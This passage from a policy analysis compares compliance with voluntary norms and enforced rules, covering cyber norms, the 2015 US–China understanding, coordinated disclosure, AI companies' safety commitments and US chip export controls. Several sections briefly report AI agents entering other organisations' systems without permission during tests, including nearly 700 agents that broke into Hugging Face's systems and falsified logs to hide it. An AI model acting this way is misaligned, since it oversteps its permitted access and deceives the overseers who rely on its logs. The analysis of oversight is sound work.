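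Politics adds to the delay in assigning blame. An intelligence agency may be sure who is responsible but unwilling to reveal how it knows, and its government may want to wait for allies to join the accusation. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia within days of the 2015 attack on their power grid, but American prosecutors did not bring charges until October 2020. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide from Ukraine in June 2017. As Fearon's model implies, delays this long weaken any threat of retaliation. They also give a government that wants to avoid confrontation a respectable reason to wait.

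Espionage mostly falls outside the norms. None of the eleven norms refers to it, although Digital Watch's introduction to them mentions refraining from cyber espionage. Every government with the skill to spy through computer networks does so, and international law has no general ban on peacetime spying. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said the United States would not have hesitated given the same chance.

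This exception makes norm F harder to apply. A hacker who enters a power company's network to study it needs much the same access as one who means to shut it down. The victim can't be sure of the intruder's purpose, and if the intruder's government admits to the intrusion, it can always claim the hacker was only studying the network.

### The US–China understanding on commercial theft

The United States did object to espionage that stole companies' secrets to help their competitors. American officials had long accused China of this, and China denied it. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for serious cyber attacks, including theft of trade secrets. By the end of August newspapers were reporting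 that his administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Obama told business leaders that the dispute would significantly strain relations unless China resolved it.

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015). They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and to hold a high-level meeting twice a year to review how promptly they had done so (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). The promise had no legal force. At the same news conference, Obama repeated the threat of sanctions and asked whether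 actions would follow the words (Associated Press, *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*, 2015).

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published figures on 72 hacker groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It had counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

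Much of the fall came too early for the understanding to have caused it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016) that most of the decline preceded the understanding. The monthly figures make that less certain. If July 2015 was a typical month, the number had fallen by about 30 by then and fell by at least another 35 afterwards. By Goldsmith's reading of the chart, it was below ten from that autumn, so a large drop came within a few months of the summit. But the threat of sanctions was also strongest in those months, and the data can't separate its effect from that of the understanding.

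Observers have offered several other explanations:

- **Reform inside China.** Xi was bringing the armed forces' hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Some of the commercial theft may have been a sideline that Beijing had not ordered. Goldsmith found this the most convincing explanation, and suggested that American accusations helped Xi by showing him what his own units were doing.
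- **Criminal charges.** Some American officials credited the indictments of 2014, as MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports. The timing fits, since the decline began within months of them.
- **Greater care.** Hackers who choose fewer targets and hide better will appear less often in a security company's records. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly through its customers, and it described the remaining activity as more focused and still successful.

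FireEye also found no sign that the groups still active had changed their behaviour together, which might have suggested a single order from Beijing. Thirteen of them broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. These intrusions did not necessarily break the promise, which forbids theft only for commercial purposes. A government may steal the design of an aircraft part to copy or sell the part, or to learn how to shoot the aircraft down.

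FireEye's count also covered government bodies as well as companies, in the United States and 25 other countries. A promise to the United States about trade secrets doesn't explain why so many kinds of intrusions declined in so many places. The reforms explain that better, though China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle that November.

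The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the understanding. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working alongside the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries, and said this violated the 2015 commitment. China rejected the accusation. The United States was by then in a trade war with China, partly over stolen technology, and had a political interest in finding a breach. But the charges described a campaign that began in about 2014 and continued through 2015, so one important group may never have stopped.

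The understanding probably had some effect for a year or two, together with reforms that Xi wanted anyway and a credible threat of sanctions, but it is hard to credit it with more. The worsening relationship may also have removed part of the reason for restraint, because tariffs already in place can't deter a breach.

### Treaties as the alternative

Russia has argued since the first session of the 2021–2025 working group that voluntary norms mainly benefit the states with the most advanced technology. In 2023 it presented a draft UN convention on information security with six co-sponsors, including Belarus, Cuba and North Korea. Canada, Germany and the United States replied that the problem is that states do not keep the commitments they have already made. The argument resumed at the Global Mechanism in July 2026, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*. It resumed again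 in October over a Russian draft resolution that France and Ukraine strongly criticized (PressAfrik, *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*).

Binding treaties do exist on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalize hacking and related acts and to help each other with investigations. All EU members, the United States and Japan have joined it. Russia refused, partly over a provision on foreign investigators' access to data, and campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and the EU signed it in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

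These treaties deal with crimes by private people, so they cannot replace norm F. They also depend on governments that want to cooperate. As the CircleID article points out, the UN convention can do little when local officials are involved in the crime. A treaty that bound states' own hackers would set clearer obligations than the norms, but attributing attacks would be just as difficult. It might also exclude spying, as the norms do, because the states with the best intelligence services would be unlikely to sign otherwise.

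### Disclosure of software flaws

Software companies and security researchers usually follow a norm called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a fix. When the fix is ready or the time runs out, the researcher publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, allows 120.

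According to its published figures, Project Zero reported 376 flaws to makers under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. By February 2022 the makers had fixed 351 (93%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. In 2021, about one in seven fixes needed the 14-day extension that Project Zero grants to makers who are nearly ready, and only one fix missed the extended deadline.

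The deadline works because the researcher can enforce it alone. Publishing is only a small burden for the researcher and may even bring some credit, so this norm avoids the problem that punishers faced in Axelrod's simulation. Nobody has to investigate a breach either, because it is clear on day 91 whether the maker has released a fix. A maker that ignores the report leaves its own customers exposed and has to explain why it did nothing for three months.

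There is also evidence that publishing software flaws leads makers to fix them faster. In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues compared how quickly makers fixed flaws before and after the details became public. They found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Makers may have been responding to attacks that followed publication as well as to embarrassment, but both result from disclosure.

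Project Zero's figures are limited because it reports mostly to large companies with their own security teams, including Google. The figures also cover only flaws that somebody reported. They leave out flaws sold to brokers who supply governments, and a researcher can often earn far more by selling a serious flaw this way than by reporting it. Governments don't promise to report every flaw they know about either. The United States supports norm J, but it has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work.

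Laws have begun to govern parts of this custom. The NIS2 Directive requires each EU member to have a policy on coordinated disclosure. Since 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could let the state learn of them early and exploit them. AI may put more strain on disclosure deadlines. Several delegations told the Global Mechanism in July that AI automates the discovery of flaws. If attackers find the same flaws sooner, leaving them unfixed for 90 days becomes riskier.

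### The six conditions in cyberspace

| Condition for compliance without enforcement | UN norm on critical infrastructure | US–China understanding | Coordinated disclosure, for software makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little gain from a breach | Not met in a war or crisis | Not met: trade secrets are valuable | Mostly met: a fix usually costs less than the harm from leaving the flaw open |
| Others can see a breach in time | Weak | Weak: theft is hard to see and its purpose harder to prove | Met |
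| A precise line | Weak | Partly: the forbidden purpose is clear, but not how to show it | Met: a number of days |
| Few capable actors, all of them inside | Not met: all states have endorsed it, but many states and gangs are capable | Met: two governments | Not met, but each case involves only a few parties |
| Each expects the others to comply | Weak | Weak from the start | Strong |
| A breach has a cost without a court | Weak: occasional sanctions and public blame | Met at first, through the threat of sanctions | Met: the researcher publishes |

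The number of states that endorse a norm explains very little about what it achieves. Every UN member supports the norm on critical infrastructure, but no state has undertaken to respond when another state's power grid is attacked. The 2015 understanding between the United States and China began with only two governments, which distrusted each other, yet it coincided with a large fall in intrusions. The United States, which traded heavily with China, had backed it with a specific threat.

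A researcher can publish a flaw without needing allies or revealing secret sources, and the maker has few ways to retaliate. Diplomats can't easily copy this advantage, because a government that wants to punish an attack on its infrastructure must first convince others that it has identified the right attacker. It may have to reveal how it knows, and it then risks retaliation against the same infrastructure.

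## Voluntary commitments on AI by companies and governments

Outsiders can count the days until a software maker fixes a flaw, but they can't watch an AI company guard its model weights or decide whether a new model is safe to release. They depend largely on what the company chooses to publish. Companies and governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, and researchers have measured how well companies kept some of them.

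### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to a list of commitments that they had negotiated with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises:

1. Have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities and other faults, which the industry calls red-teaming.
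2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish the abilities, limitations and safety tests of important new models.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
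8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Only the third promise directly concerns who can get access to a model. Companies that make it commit to letting only employees who need the weights for their work access them, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights somewhere secure. The promise doesn't stop a company from publishing weights, and none of the eight promises deals with compute. The companies intended to keep all eight until regulations on the same issues came into force.

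Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, taking the wording from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

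The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google satisfied one. The other eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic had published anything about a programme against insider threats.

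A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found a breach. The companies promised to publish what they were doing only in the sixth promise. A company may protect its weights well and keep the details secret because describing the defences could help a thief. The promise also fits some signatories poorly because they mostly don't develop models. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

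Other parts of the scoring were generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies earned the points without doing anything. Leaving out the watermarking indicators lowers the overall average to about 47%. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

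None of these scores measures the effect of the promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers would do that without a promise. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be another case of the selection problem. They recommend that companies report within about six months what they have done to keep a promise, so that readers can tell whether the promise changed anything.

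### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured the next major set of voluntary commitments, which were more demanding. AI developers promised to write safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models tolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, including the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

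Each company promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. It agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold. Keeping that promise could mean giving up a product after spending heavily on it, whereas most of the 2023 promises cost companies little.

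The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. xAI's first version, dated 10 February 2025, was a draft. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies named above, had not published one by November 2025.

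The promise made at the Seoul summit probably led some companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, but the other nine came after the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of all frameworks in 2025. A burst of first-time publications around a deadline is better evidence of an effect than a compliance rate alone. But companies also knew that the European Union was preparing rules that would require such documents, so the summit may be only part of the reason they published them.

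Publishing a framework doesn't commit a company to much if the wording is loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%.

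These low scores do not show that companies broke their commitments, because nobody in Seoul promised to meet the nuclear industry's standards. Stelling and colleagues also assessed the companies' documents rather than their conduct. A more serious finding is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their most important promises, including those about pausing development. They also often left it unclear who would make the decision. This wording makes it hard for critics to show that a company has broken a promise. Several companies also measured risk relative to what competitors' models could already do, so they could all loosen their standards together by pointing to one another.

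### How the promises change

A company can also rewrite its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Zhu found 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened a commitment, deleted it or moved it to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

Many of these changes are hard to notice. Six of the seven companies published an account of their revisions, such as a list of changes or a blog post, and xAI published none. The six did not clearly identify 64% of their substantive changes. In about half of those cases the company named the general subject but did not say what had changed, and in the rest it did not mention the subject at all. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment (70% not clearly identified) than about strengthening one (52%).

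Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research and development, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", with no number or dates, and its announcement described the capability levels as sharpened. Both versions leave the company some discretion, but the old one included a figure and a baseline period that outsiders could use to measure the speedup.

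Zhu's figures need some caution. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of classification, and no second person checked it independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample, and their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely. They labelled nearly as many changes as weakened commitments, though, at 77% and 78% of traced changes in the sample against Zhu's 85%. The count also gives every change equal weight, although one deleted promise can matter more than many small edits.

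### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one such deletion. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

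Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Instead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains safety recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with a procedure for outside review. It also has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented some of the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

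Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others kept going without strong safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

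This position, keeping a norm while the other party breaches it, has the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument is coherent, but it also applied in September 2023, when no rival had made a similar promise. The change was in Anthropic's expectation that others would follow. That fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people prefer to comply only while they believe others will.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them now considered safety promises from any AI company worthless, and asked why others should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

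Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what readers thought it had promised. The policy always allowed updates, and the company announced this one openly and gave its reasons, which is better than training in secret past its own limit. But a promise that a company can withdraw once keeping it becomes a burden can't restrain the company in the situation the promise was written for. Anthropic also did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 substantive changes that Zhu counted in this revision. Of those 86, 56 weakened, deleted or moved a commitment and only four strengthened one. The company published marked-up comparisons for its other recent revisions, including the three that followed in April and May 2026, but not for this one, its largest.

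*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that several AI companies have delayed or restricted releases because of their own safety tests. Those cases are more informative than a published policy because the company gave something up. The paper still rates voluntary commitments as the weakest of the arrangements it compares, since companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise the promises themselves. If one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to do the same.

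### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers: a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company acts on the findings. During training and after release, the controls are to monitor whether models behave as intended and what they can do, including in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.

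Infosecurity Magazine connects the clause on hacking to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The incidents had embarrassed these three of the six signatories, so they had reasons to fix the problem with or without an accord.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until those standards exist, each company can decide what counts as an adequate control. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so outsiders may never learn what they found. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

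Several executives attended the ceremony but did not sign the accord, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

It is too early to judge compliance. A useful first check will be whether a company that had no outside auditor in September hires one and gives it enough access to find problems.

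### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) instead counts six countries and ten companies, with Sakana AI as the tenth.

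The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the American accord. Google has therefore made none of the Paris promises and Microsoft has made none of the American ones, even though the two companies compete directly.

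The signatories made three main commitments. They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. Companies will disclose the known risks of their models and keep the ability to shut down those they control, even during training. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, with protected channels for whistleblowers.

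Some of this goes further than the accord. A shared repository would let outsiders compare companies, and an inspector could test a shutdown mechanism. But the companies promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices, so the promise doesn't require them to change how they handle it.

In the Paris Call, the developers also acknowledged the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open weights. They did not promise to test how easily people could remove a model's safeguards before publishing it, or to withhold a model that failed the test. A stronger clause would have been hard to agree on, because Mistral publishes open-weight models and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for downloading them.

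| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and others |
| Governments | United States | Nine, without the United States or China |
| Outside checks | An auditor that each company works with | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Information for the public | No common reporting format | A shared repository of non-sensitive findings |
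| Open weights | No limits | Acknowledges the risk, sets no limits |
| Level of risk at which a company must stop | None | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau made the same point to Global News. He did not object to the content, but thought the call would fail unless regulators followed it up, because earlier voluntary promises had failed. The record since 2023 only partly supports his view. Companies did publish reports and frameworks after promising to, so the promise of a shared repository may well be kept. There is much less evidence that a promise has stopped a company from doing something profitable.

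### A warning channel between the United States and China

Governments have also made promises to each other. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

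At their summit in Washington later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The channel is meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. One country's AI agent might break into a hospital's network in the other country without anyone ordering it to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, describes a similar incident within the industry, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably have taken it for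 an American attack.

War on the Rocks classes the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. The arrangement has no verification or enforcement, and it doesn't limit what either country may build. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

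Such measures have a mixed history. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and American officials used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2016 President Obama used its successor to warn Russia about interference in the American election. But countries can easily abandon these measures when relations worsen. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

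An AI incident channel between the US and China would need more preparation than a simple hotline. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones justify a warning. Otherwise the US government might not know what to tell China, or might learn of an incident from the newspapers. A voluntary commitment between the two countries may therefore depend on enforced rules within each.

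The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, again citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. On 10 November Bessent had set out plans for the dialogue, including exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

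Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side gives up much by agreeing to this, since generals are unlikely to want a machine to start a war alone. The agreement would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether a person made a decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

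The US rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. The United States was therefore using an enforced rule to limit China's compute and a voluntary arrangement to manage the dangers of the AI both countries were building.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to reduce its members' dependence on unfriendly suppliers.

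According to VOA, the signatories said they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) is weaker. It mentions theft and "illicit transfer" only in its definition of sensitive technologies, which are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI whose loss to hostile actors would give them a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The signatories affirmed that protecting such technologies is "a shared endeavor", reaffirmed an earlier pledge to cooperate on enforcing their respective policies, and resolved to set up working groups.

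No country promised in the declaration to inspect shipments, share customs records or prosecute smugglers. The wording is broad enough to cover both advanced chips and stolen model weights, but how a country handles either still depends on its own laws. The declaration may help governments agree on what to protect, which they must do before any joint enforcement. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with security, but it is too early to know whether it will produce anything.

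The ten members do not include Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters, or the Netherlands, the home of ASML. The US official in charge expected the Netherlands to sign the following week, together with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). In response to the agreement, China's foreign ministry said that it opposes closed and exclusive groups in AI.

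### Which promises meet the six conditions

The accord and the Paris Call contain several kinds of promise, so the table sorts the commitments by what a company or government agrees to do.

| Condition for compliance without enforcement | Companies test models and publish reports | Companies hold back a dangerous model | US–China incident channel | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
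| Little gain from a breach | Mostly met: reports cost little and help sales | Not met while rivals keep going | Partly: warnings help both sides but can reveal weaknesses | Partly: members want to protect the technology but also to sell it |
| Others can see a breach in time | Partly: a missing report is visible, a poor test is not | Weak: the company holds the test results | Weak: silence may mean that nothing happened | Weak: no inspections or common reporting |
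| A precise line | Weak | Weak: each company sets its own thresholds | Not met: no public threshold for a warning | Not met |
| Few capable actors, all of them inside | Partly: most leading American companies have signed something | Not met | Met: two governments | Partly: key suppliers are missing |
| Each expects the others to comply | Mixed | Weak: Anthropic gave this as a reason to withdraw | Untested | Untested |
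| A breach has a cost without a court | Weak: bad publicity | Weak: criticism, and perhaps the loss of staff | Partly: the other side can stop sending warnings | Weak |

The first two columns explain most of the record since 2023. Companies have kept promises to publish documents, which costs little and which any reader can check. But they have weakened or qualified promises to hold back a model, which could put them behind competitors and which depend on tests that only the companies can see. Apart from possible legal action over misleading statements, the main penalty for breaking either kind of promise is bad publicity, which is much better at getting a company to publish a cheap report than at stopping it from releasing a product worth billions.

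The incident channel has better prospects than the pledge to pause, because a government doesn't gain a lasting lead by failing to send a warning. Still, each side would rather receive warnings than give them. A company or ministry that has just lost control of an AI system will want to hide it. The other country may take a long time to trace the resulting attack, or never manage to, which would protect whoever stayed silent, as with the UN norms on cyberspace.

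Companies' promise to protect model weights matters most for controlling access, but outsiders know less about whether they keep it than about any other promise. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of the defences would help thieves. An independent auditor could inspect the defences and publish only a verdict. The accord provides for auditors to check the controls on how models behave, but none of its four layers requires anyone to check who can copy the weights.

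## Enforced rules on chips and rented computing power

Since 2022 the United States has used licences to limit who can get advanced AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In October 2023 it tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered some model weights, would have gone much further by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen allies and partners would have been able to buy without one, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Most other countries would have faced a cap for 2025 to 2027 that Rhodium Group's *Silent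 Saboteurs* (2025) put at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement, but for the next 18 months companies were unsure how much of BIS's earlier guidance still held, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer and faster than the H100's.

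### The remote-access rule step by step

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the renting of computing power mainly by controlling the sale and use of the chips. For example, a server maker that receives an order for 1,000 H100s from a cloud company in Japan has to find out, before shipping the chips, who rents computing power from that company. The rule covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Tokyo office of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

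The server maker needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to such customers. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, which must cover direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) describes this as a duty to know the customer's customers.

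The controls continue to apply after delivery. If the Japanese company later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. The one notable exemption covers compute used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the exporter has to report it to BIS.

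Data centres that served these customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This requirement applies to anyone providing "significant" compute, which the rule does not define, although BIS seems to mean the same threshold. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that misses the deadline can therefore expect difficulty obtaining its next delivery of chips, but it is less clear what law it would break by continuing to serve these customers until then.

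A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their intended use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these five countries. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

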